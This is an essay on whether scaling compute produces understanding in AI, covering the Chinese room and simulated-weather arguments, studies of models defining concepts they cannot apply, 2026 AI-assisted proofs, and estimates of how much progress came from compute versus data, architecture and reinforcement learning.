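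The weather-simulator argument draws a conclusion about the network from a claim about its training data. Premise 1 is most plausible as a claim about the data, at least for networks that learn from passive records. Premise 4, that understanding differs in kind from accurate correlation, is most plausible as a claim about what a system contains and can do. To connect the two, a critic would need to show that training on correlations can produce only correlations, and Othello-GPT is a counterexample. The critic can still make the narrower claim that such training often produces only rules that fail outside the range of the data. The orbits, videos and cyclones all support that claim, and it has to be tested separately for each subject and kind of training.

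## Is a model of human language like a model of the weather?

John Searle drew a similar analogy between weather and minds in 1980. He argued that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, so nobody should expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. But Searle was asking whether running any program, however good, is enough for a mind, while the weather-simulator argument is about what extra compute adds to a program.

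### Storms, sums and minds

Searle defended his answer with a thought experiment, which he restated in The New York Review of Books in 1982. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in strings of symbols, and he follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle thought a computer that followed the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either. Even if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he still wouldn't know what any symbol meant.

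Searle describes the answers given by the man in the Chinese room as perfect, so the thought experiment gives no reason to expect a program to fail at anything. It concerns understanding only as an inner state. It also applies equally to every program, including those that use ideas nobody has had yet. Searle believed that machines can think, since brains are machines, but that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to a brain's. His argument therefore gives little support to a critic who says that deep learning needs new ideas, because most new ideas in AI would be implemented as new programs.

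Searle's opponents agreed with him that nobody would expect a simulated storm to get them wet. Dennett (1978), another philosopher, had said the same of a meteorologist's simulated hurricane two years before Searle's paper. His point was that a simulation never has to be indistinguishable from the thing it simulates.

In Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), three students argue about the same example. Sandy, who thinks machines could think, suggests that a detailed enough simulated hurricane would really drench the simulated people in its path. Chris answers that the simulation would never be wet, and Sandy eventually admits that calling it a hurricane is rather silly. But Sandy argues that thought is different. Billions of physically different brains all think, so Sandy concludes that thinking must be a pattern of activity that could also occur in some other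 material.

When Pat asks how anyone could tell that a computer had the right pattern, Sandy proposes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Chris objects that this examines only outward behavior. Sandy replies that people have no better evidence about one another. That is partly true, but people also know that they have the same kind of brain as each other, which a computer does not have.

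Arithmetic is the simplest case in which the storm comparison fails. If a computer simulates a cashier adding 12 and 30, it gets 42, and the customer can pay the bill. The simulation can produce a real sum because a sum is only information, whereas simulated rain can't fill a reservoir, which needs water. Searle pointed out that his pocket calculator prints 9 for 3 × 3 without understanding that "3" means 3. In answer to a similar complaint about cash registers, Sandy says that a cash register may not feel like a schoolchild doing sums, but that feeling was never part of what "calculation" meant. Both points can be right, since a device can calculate without knowing what numbers are.

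A weather simulator's forecasts are real information, even though its rain isn't real. Proofs, translations and diagnoses are also information, and a correct one is equally useful whether a person or a program produced it. For questions about what AI will be able to do, its output is therefore better compared to a forecast than to a storm.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers tried to say in general which properties a simulation shares with the original. He calls mentality an organizational invariant, meaning that any system whose parts affect one another in the same pattern as a brain's would have a mind, whatever the parts were made of. Digestion is not an organizational invariant, because a program can copy the causal pattern of a stomach without breaking down any food. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, replied that simulating cognition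 doesn't produce cognition, just as simulating a comet doesn't produce a comet.

The rainstorm example can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept that a simulated storm isn't wet. They disagree about whether thinking is like wetness, which a simulation lacks, or like addition, which a simulation performs. People still use the example in arguments about whether AI could be conscious. In *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI*, Reichert responds to those arguments and considers the question far from obvious in either direction.

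Chalmers's view also may not apply to language models, because it covers systems with the same causal organisation as a brain, such as a sufficiently detailed brain simulation. A network trained on text doesn't have to copy that organisation and might produce the same sentences in some other way. Someone can therefore agree that a simulated brain would think and still doubt that a language model does.

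In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) used the weather to argue that computing speed matters to having a mind. Meteorologists knew the equations, but even the largest supercomputers could not solve them fast enough for accurate forecasts, and Dennett thought brains might be just as hard to simulate. He imagined one program running on two machines, one a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world, and Dennett was willing to say that only the fast one had a mind. On this view, more compute can produce a mind without any change to the program.

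Dennett cited an estimate that the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. He was willing to bet that anything as clever as a film robot would turn out to be controlled by an organic brain. Supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁵ operations a second. But Dennett assumed that the machine already had the right program, so his argument gives no reason to expect that speed will produce one.

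### Predicting people who reason

Weather models and language models also differ in what they predict. Air doesn't hold beliefs or draw conclusions, so a program wouldn't need to do either to predict the weather, however accurate the forecast. People do both, and what they write depends partly on what they have concluded. A program may have to reach the same conclusions to predict their writing beyond some level of accuracy.

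Gwern claims that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction" because "truth is one and error many". A program with a mistaken idea of what is happening in a story will eventually predict the wrong word, so only a program with a correct idea will keep predicting well.

A new detective story has eight suspects, and near the end the detective says "The murderer is" and gives a name. A program that has learned only how names tend to occur in stories might give each suspect one chance in eight, while one that had used the clues might give the culprit nine chances in ten. The author may have chosen the culprit before starting to write, in which case predicting the name takes detective work that the author never had to do.

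A new proof is a less straightforward example, because its last line often repeats the theorem stated at the top, and a program could predict that line by copying. A calculation in the middle is a better test. Suppose the proof uses the last digit of 7²⁰²⁶. The powers of 7 end in 7, 9, 3 and 1, in a repeating pattern. Dividing 2,026 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer is the second digit in the pattern, 9. If no earlier text contains this answer, a program that can only narrow it down to those four digits has a one in four chance of guessing it, and to do much better it needs some equivalent of the calculation.

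These examples answer one part of the weather-simulator argument. Greater accuracy could bring a program that models the output of reasoning closer to reasoning itself, even if it never does so for a weather simulator. But the examples show only that reasoning would help with prediction, not how much it would lower the loss or whether a network could lower the loss as much in easier ways.

### What a low average loss can prove

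Gwern describes human-level prediction in two ways: as an average loss below about 0.7 bits per character, and as predicting every string of text as well as a person would. The second condition is much stronger. A model that met it could answer questions, learn mathematics from a tutor and do any writing job about as well as a person. If understanding is a matter of performance, there would be little reason to deny that such a model had human-level understanding, at least in tasks people can do in text.

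Matching the human average is much weaker evidence. In the detective story, giving the culprit one chance in eight adds log₂ 8, or 3 bits, to the program's total loss. If the novel is 300,000 characters long, solving the mystery perfectly would lower the average loss by only 3/300,000, or 0.00001 bits per character. Slightly better predictions of spelling, punctuation and the names of villages could lower it by 0.01 bits per character, which is a thousand times as much. A program could therefore match the human average while being worse than people at anything that takes thought, provided it was better at predicting surface detail.

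Programs can predict text surprisingly well from surface detail. In a passage Gwern quotes, the machine learning researcher Ronan Collobert and colleagues compare two measurements of English. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess upcoming characters and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 1996 Teahan and Cleary reached 1.46 bits with a program that used only statistics of short character sequences. That is within 0.2 bits of the top of Shannon's range, yet few people would say the program understood English.

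Gwern takes this as a sign that the last fraction of a bit is the most valuable. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down a flight of stairs, and people differ mainly in rare decisions, one of which can put someone in prison. A small improvement in the average may matter a great deal if it comes from the hard cases. But ordinary training on text gives those cases no extra weight, so three bits lost on the murderer count the same as three bits lost on misspelt villages.

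The calculation for a single novel does understate the reward for learning to reason. Keeping track of who knows what helps with every detective story, as well as with court reports, letters and gossip. If the skill theory of scaling is right that networks learn the most widely useful skills first, they should learn this well before they memorise the plot of any one book. Reasoning that helps with only a handful of texts would come very late, if at all.

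Human writing also contains mistakes, and a good predictor has to account for them. The product of 17 and 24 is 408. If a tenth of the people who write down the answer put 418, a program minimizes its average loss by giving 418 a probability of 10%. So the best prediction can differ from the best answer. Errors aren't always spread across many wrong answers either, because people tend to make the same mistakes. A model could still work out that the answer is 408 and then allow for human carelessness, but its predictions would not show directly which answer it would give if someone wanted the truth.

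A program can also use writers' habits as a shortcut. Writers of detective stories seldom make the first suspect guilty. If habits like this rule out four of the eight suspects, then without following any clues, a program that has learned them has one of the three bits it needs to identify the culprit.

Some of what leads a writer to a sentence can't be recovered from the text. A mathematician may try ten approaches and publish only the one that worked. A doctor's note may give a diagnosis but leave out the scan that led to it. A newspaper may report that yesterday's high in Cleveland was 14 °C, which depends on the weather rather than on the sentences before it. Othello-GPT could reconstruct the board because the list of moves determined it completely. Most writing reveals much less about what led the writer to it, so a model often can only predict what people usually write in such cases.

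### What else could count as understanding

If average loss is a poor test, researchers need other evidence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, and David Krakauer, who studies complex systems, surveyed the debate about language models in 2023. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) cites their survey as a call for a broader science of intelligence that would catalogue different modes of understanding instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. On that approach, no single test could settle whether a model understands, and scale could give a model some kinds of understanding but not others.

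*Reading Without a Reader* also describes a distinction that fits this approach, between formal competence (command of a language's patterns) and functional competence (the ability to use the language to deal with the world). Language models have strong formal competence but uneven functional competence. Similarly, the human brain's language network is distinct from the systems it reasons with. Fluent text is therefore evidence only of formal competence. Testing functional competence requires tasks in which the words must fit the facts, and average loss on ordinary text is a weak indicator of performance on those tasks.

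*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes a definition of understanding that could apply to machines as well as people. Under this definition, a system understands a property of a thing if it has an internal model that captures real regularities in the thing and is stably linked to it, and if the system can use the model to predict the property reliably. A regularity is real if it can be described more briefly than the data it covers and helps predict them better than chance. Understanding comes in degrees. The modular-addition network had none while it relied on a memorised table of sums, and gained some when it developed a procedure.

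Freeborn doesn't think curve fitting rules this out. Many networks fit a surface made of flat pieces, much as in the grid picture of scaling, but that surface can capture a real regularity. According to Freeborn, networks' understanding is usually "fractured" into pieces that work locally, in terms that often don't match the natural variables of the subject. FourCastNet's patchy grasp of cyclones seems to fit this description.

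On this account, a compact internal model that predicts well across a wide range of conditions would be evidence of understanding. More compute can help produce one, as longer training did for modular addition. It is less clear that more compute would join the pieces together. Freeborn leaves language models for later work because they raise two questions that people often confuse: whether a model understands human language, and whether that gives it any understanding of the world.

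Under Freeborn's definition, premise 3 of the weather-simulator argument seems to be false. The premise assumes that a simulator on a faster computer understands no more than before. But a physics-based weather model contains a compact description of how air behaves, observations connect it to the real atmosphere, and it predicts well. By these criteria it seems to understand a good deal about the weather, and a finer grid that represents thunderstorms directly would seem to improve its understanding. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a more demanding definition than this one, which Freeborn calls deliberately thin. Freeborn does not claim that it is enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding.

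Mitchell's own work emphasizes concepts and analogy more. Someone who has the concept of being inside something can apply it to a coin in a box, a prisoner in a cell, a clause in brackets and cases nobody has mentioned before. Mitchell helped design ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that test such abilities with small coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are in 16 groups, each based on one concept.

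*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that people and AI models gave for these puzzles. Some correct rules relied on a shortcut instead of the idea the puzzle was meant to test. These made up 19% of the models' correct rules (158 of 844) and 5% of people's (122 of 2,334). A test that marked only the final grids could miss this difference. People also mentioned objects more often and used more words related to the intended concept in 13 of the 16 groups, though sometimes only slightly more. Word choice is weaker evidence, because a solver may see a shape as an object and still describe it square by square.

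Understanding in Mitchell's sense depends less on getting the right answer than on finding the right rule and being able to use it in new cases. The models gave the intended rule for about four-fifths of their correct answers, so they were not relying mainly on shortcuts. These totals don't separate models by compute, so they can't show whether larger models would use fewer shortcuts.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

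In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues looked for models that can explain a concept but can't use it. Keyon Vafa also led the experiment with planetary orbits.

Mancoridis and colleagues begin by asking why a short exam can show that a person understands a concept. They treat each possible interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid. One interpretation is correct, and people hold only a few of the many possible wrong ones. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. The paper defines a keystone set as a minimal set of questions that no person with a wrong interpretation could answer entirely correctly.

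A machine might misinterpret a concept in a way no person would, and so answer every keystone question correctly but still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call these errors potemkins, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly identified its own words as not rhyming.

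Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples, write new ones, and edit partial ones so that they did or didn't fit the concept. In a separate test of nine models, each model wrote an example or a counterexample and later had to judge whether what it had written fitted the concept. The paper doubles the error rates for classification and self-disagreement so that guessing would score 1, but the table gives them without the doubling.

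| Model | Misclassified examples | Failed to write an example | Failed to edit an example | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| All models tested | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

These results are roughly what a critic of scaling would expect. Definitions of a sonnet or a Nash equilibrium appear in thousands of documents, so a model can learn to state these definitions by predicting text, but applying them to a new case requires more than repeating them.

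However, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical essay, points out that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tests to people. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, and plenty of people who can define a sonnet would struggle to write one. Some of the classification questions used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts decided which biases the posts showed. It would help to know how often other people agreed with those labels. The essay also halves all three error rates for using concepts, though the researchers had doubled only the classification rate. Its author still accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalised badly, and guesses that people would make fewer errors.

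Mancoridis and colleagues answered part of this criticism in advance. They gave examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, and they tried a stricter keystone set that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to answer all of the next ten questions correctly. This is a hard standard, since a model that is right 95% of the time, independently on each question, would get all ten right only 60% of the time.

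In a third test, a model answered questions it had written and then graded the answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers, so that it could not do well by approving every answer. The grades differed from what they should have been 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, because a model might also approve its own mistakes. But the test counts any slip in answering or grading as a failure to understand the concept, and people sometimes slip on concepts they understand.

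DeepSeek made R1 and V3 from the same base model, and gave R1 extra training in working through problems step by step. R1's judgments contradicted its own examples much less often than V3's did, but R1 was no better at writing examples and was worse at editing them. A model can therefore become more consistent without becoming much better at using concepts. The comparison is weak evidence about scale, because the training method changed as well as the amount of compute. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026.

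A related gap still existed then. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) studies reasoning about other people's beliefs, which Gwern's example of schemers at a dinner also requires. Models did better on explicit questions about mental states than on questions that required them to apply that knowledge. Researchers closed part of the gap with better prompts, worked examples or further training. This might mean that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it, although, according to the paper, the comparison alone doesn't prove this.

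*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) contrasts language models with a skilled craftsman who can't explain how he does his work. A model may give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, so a good explanation is poor evidence of understanding unless the model can also use what it has explained.

A fairer test of scale would train several models by the same method with increasing amounts of compute, and compare how well they define concepts with how well they use them. If the models got better at defining concepts but not at using them, that would support the claim that compute only makes models better at capturing correlations. If they improved at both until they used concepts as well as they defined them, including concepts invented for the test, defenders of that claim would have to explain what was still missing from the models'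 performance.

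## How far have scaled systems come, and how much of it is due to compute alone?

Developers don't run controlled experiments of that kind on their best models. From one release to the next, they change the data, the training method and the way the model works through a problem, as well as the amount of compute, which makes it harder to tell how much of the progress came from compute. Their systems can still show whether deep learning has stalled on problems that the training data don't answer, as the performance version of the weather-simulator argument predicts.

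### Proofs that no text contained

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof the next day.

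In a letter quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that he had seen how two very different ideas worked together in a simplified problem, and that he guided Claude to the setting where they might work for the real one. Claude then got ahead of him. Part of the argument involves a sum over the primes and their powers up to some number X, and Claude suggested applying an operation called a theta lift √X times in a row, which means 1,000 times if X is a million. Alpöge expected that line alone to astonish other mathematicians.

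Claude can't have recited this proof, because nobody had written it. Alpöge calls it a descendant of an earlier argument about a related problem, so a critic could say that it only recombines known techniques, but most human proofs also build on earlier work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that people prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. Explaining the proof is a separate achievement from finding it, and Fields medalist James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands it.

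The proof followed several months of similar results. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about the fluid equations that weather models approximate, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one in November. On October 6 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told the Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even this weaker result in his lifetime (*AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*).

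The quasi-Riemann result was part of a larger release. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that day, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven of these problems, which mathematicians had left open.

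Progress on broader tests has also been fast. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of hard questions from many academic subjects. The best model scored 8% in the paper that introduced it, by Phan and colleagues (January 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 could use tools, so part of the rise may come from the tools rather than the model.

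### Where the same systems do badly

Two tests of research judgement give opposite impressions. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 plan experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

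With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The scores below chance may therefore be bad luck, and even 60% is only weak evidence of skill. But if the newer models had judged proposals as well as people do, the test would very probably have shown it.

One difference between the two tests is that the planner can use an experiment's result to judge whether the last choice was good, while a research proposal provides no such feedback. Lean proofs are an extreme case of this feedback, since the computer accepts or rejects every line. Understanding AI's article on the Riemann proof raises the possibility that a model could settle a famous conjecture and still struggle to plan a wedding, because the skill involved may not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

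But easy checking can't be the whole explanation. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that people and AI were discovering mathematical results and software vulnerabilities faster than before, but found no clear change in how fast algorithms were improving. It followed seven long-running records, including those of the chess program Stockfish and a file-compression contest. A computer can score all seven automatically, and AI had contributed to two of them.

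AI performance on ordinary work inside AI companies is also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish its researchers' tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching over a training run to 35% for starting one and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

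The writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like these discredit the best-known forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates how long a task can be before agents fall below 80% success. After allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, he gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while someone who knows the code well may be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four. Naam attributes much of the discrepancy to benchmarks themselves, which favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong.

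The weather argument's general prediction has failed, because systems trained by deep learning have solved problems well outside anything in their training text. A narrower prediction about particular kinds of work still stands, but it no longer follows from a principle about correlation, since the same models succeed at one kind of novel problem and fail at another.

### What changed besides compute

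Since GPT-3 in 2020, developers have changed at least five things besides model size, so these achievements are not strong evidence for the scale-alone claim.

The first is data. In 2019 researchers could use OpenWebText, a public collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections draw on the whole internet and use trained classifiers to select the text most useful for training. Developers also use one model to generate training text for another. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished Claude 3.5 Opus and, instead of releasing it, used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

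Architecture also changed, though the transformer is still the basic design. Many models now use a mixture of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. This lets the model have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Other changes let a model attend to only part of a long text, and still others keep training stable as the network grows.

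Reinforcement learning made a larger difference to what models do. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then give it problems with checkable answers, such as programming exercises. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to successful attempts more likely. The model therefore learns from the results of its own actions as well as from what people wrote.

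This training also taught models to reason at length before they answer, which let them make use of more compute at run time. The best early demonstration came from ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet, a deep learning researcher, designed in 2019 to resist memorisation. GPT-3 solved none of them and GPT-4o about 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, reached 75.7% on one set of puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o was therefore achieved at the lower compute setting. Chollet concluded at the time that making GPT-4 bigger could not have produced these results.

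Finally, developers have turned models into agents that run programs, read the results and continue, sometimes in teams that divide up a job. In 2021 Kokotajlo described a language model that calls on copies of itself, but only in a scenario with a trillionfold increase in compute. By October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. Run-time compute has therefore become a large expense, which figures for training compute leave out.

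### The same pretraining, different abilities

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released figures that separate pretraining from what comes after it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss is measured before any reinforcement learning and so isn't affected by it. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper. He compared the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists the results for OpenAI's models.

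| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to go further with pretraining. Its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Naam reports a rule of thumb that every five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model can do. If this holds for these scores, GPT-4.5 could manage tasks four times as long as GPT-4o could, and o3 about 20 times as long.

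Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

Supporters of scale can fairly point out that reinforcement learning and long reasoning use a great deal of compute, but someone had to find a training method that turned the extra compute into ability. Scaling up the old method had produced GPT-4.5. The scale-alone claim and the main-driver view differ on whether such methods are needed, and here the evidence favours the main-driver view.

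Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them much less. Grok-3 had already used more than four times that amount by February 2025. The progress since then would be hard to explain if training compute mattered most. However, Anthropic's largest models may be among the exceptions. The figure could also understate how much compute contributed to the smaller models if Anthropic still uses large models to generate training data for them, because it doesn't include the compute used to train the large models.

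Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, interprets the same facts differently. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities and reinforcement learning as a way of drawing them out. GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which is why OpenAI then trained for it. On this view, o3's skill was already latent in a model with GPT-4o's loss, and pretraining deserves more of the credit than the table suggests.

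That can't be entirely true, since a model that spends months practising on checked problems may acquire methods it didn't have. But the model needs some starting ability, because reinforcement learning works by rewarding successful attempts. If a base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 1,000 attempts at each problem will usually include a success it can learn from. A base model that succeeds once in a billion would need a million times as many. Better pretraining can therefore make later training possible without noticeably raising scores on its own.

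Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, put a number on the division. He took 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a simple formula:

capability score = constant + a × pretraining loss + b × release date

The constant b measures how much newer models gain over older ones with the same loss. It was 6.9 points a year, while the best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year. So about 52% of the progress came from something other than better prediction of text, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The rest isn't all due to compute either, because a lower loss can come from better data or a better architecture. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models.

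### Separating methods from compute

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much they reduce the compute needed for the same result. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) collected over 200 results from language models dating from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law that treats newer methods as equivalent to having a larger model and more data, with an effect that grows each year. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though anything from 5 to 14 months would fit the data. Over the whole period, growth in compute contributed more to performance than better methods did.

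Halving every eight months means a 2.8-fold gain each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using open models. The agreement between these figures offers limited reassurance, because all three measure the total gain and none identifies the inventions behind it.

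By Ho and colleagues' estimate, methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind this gain. They trained small models with and without the period's main improvements, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. When they added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was still below a hundredfold.

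Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with increasing amounts of compute, and the transformer's lead grew as compute increased. Once they accounted for this growing lead, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

A made-up example shows why this makes credit so hard to divide. Suppose an old method and a new one do equally well on a small computer, but as compute grows, the error falls as C⁻⁰·⁰⁵ with the old method and C⁻⁰·⁰⁶ with the new. With a thousand times as much compute, the old method needs four times as much as the new one to get the same result. With a million times as much, it needs sixteen times as much. Someone who tested the new method only on the small computer would think it worthless, while someone who kept the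 old method on a bigger computer would miss most of the benefit. The sixteenfold advantage depends on both the new method and the extra compute, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of data from that of model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations. The 2025 text gave the same results as the 2019 text with a twelfth of the compute. Changes to the model over those six years reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 3.7. Together, the two gains make a 44-fold reduction, or about 1.9-fold a year, well short of the usual estimate of threefold.

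Gundlach and colleagues' results would lead one to expect this shortfall, since Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, about one thirty-thousandth of what was used to train GPT-3. They say that model improvements mattered mainly because they made large amounts of compute usable. Without those improvements, big training runs become unstable or run out of memory. Counting the FLOP an improvement saves at small scale does not capture this benefit.

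Their result also counts somewhat against the claim that scaling compute and data together is enough. At the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens. The 2019 collection already had more than that, so the gain came mostly from choosing better text, which takes ideas. Patel and Han suspect that larger models benefit less from careful selection, because they have enough capacity to handle poor text.

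The big changes since 2023 are hard to separate because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more run-time compute and long written reasoning within the same few months. Progress sped up at about that time on three of the paper's four measures of ability. The exception was a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

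### The break in the loss record

For most of 2023 to 2025, pretraining seemed to have reached its limits. Late in 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that the leading companies were disappointed with their latest large runs. Transformer noted that GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Pachocki gives a different account of what came next in an article published on November 22, 2026.

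On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Another OpenAI model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the mathematical model. This average changed only modestly, but the three models differ greatly in ability.

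METR calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes one year at the later rate.

Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. With compute growing fivefold a year, the avoidable part of the loss should shrink by about a quarter each year under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, so each year's fall should be smaller than the last. But METR's graph plots loss against the date, whereas a scaling law relates it to compute, and OpenAI hasn't said how much compute the new models used. The break could come from much larger runs, better methods, or both.

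OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI's own contributions. In *gw's Shortform*, on the internet forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research and supply of chips kept growing. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply the accumulated research and chips within a few months. If so, the steep slope reflects catching up and should flatten again. This fits the timing and also explains the long flat stretch before.

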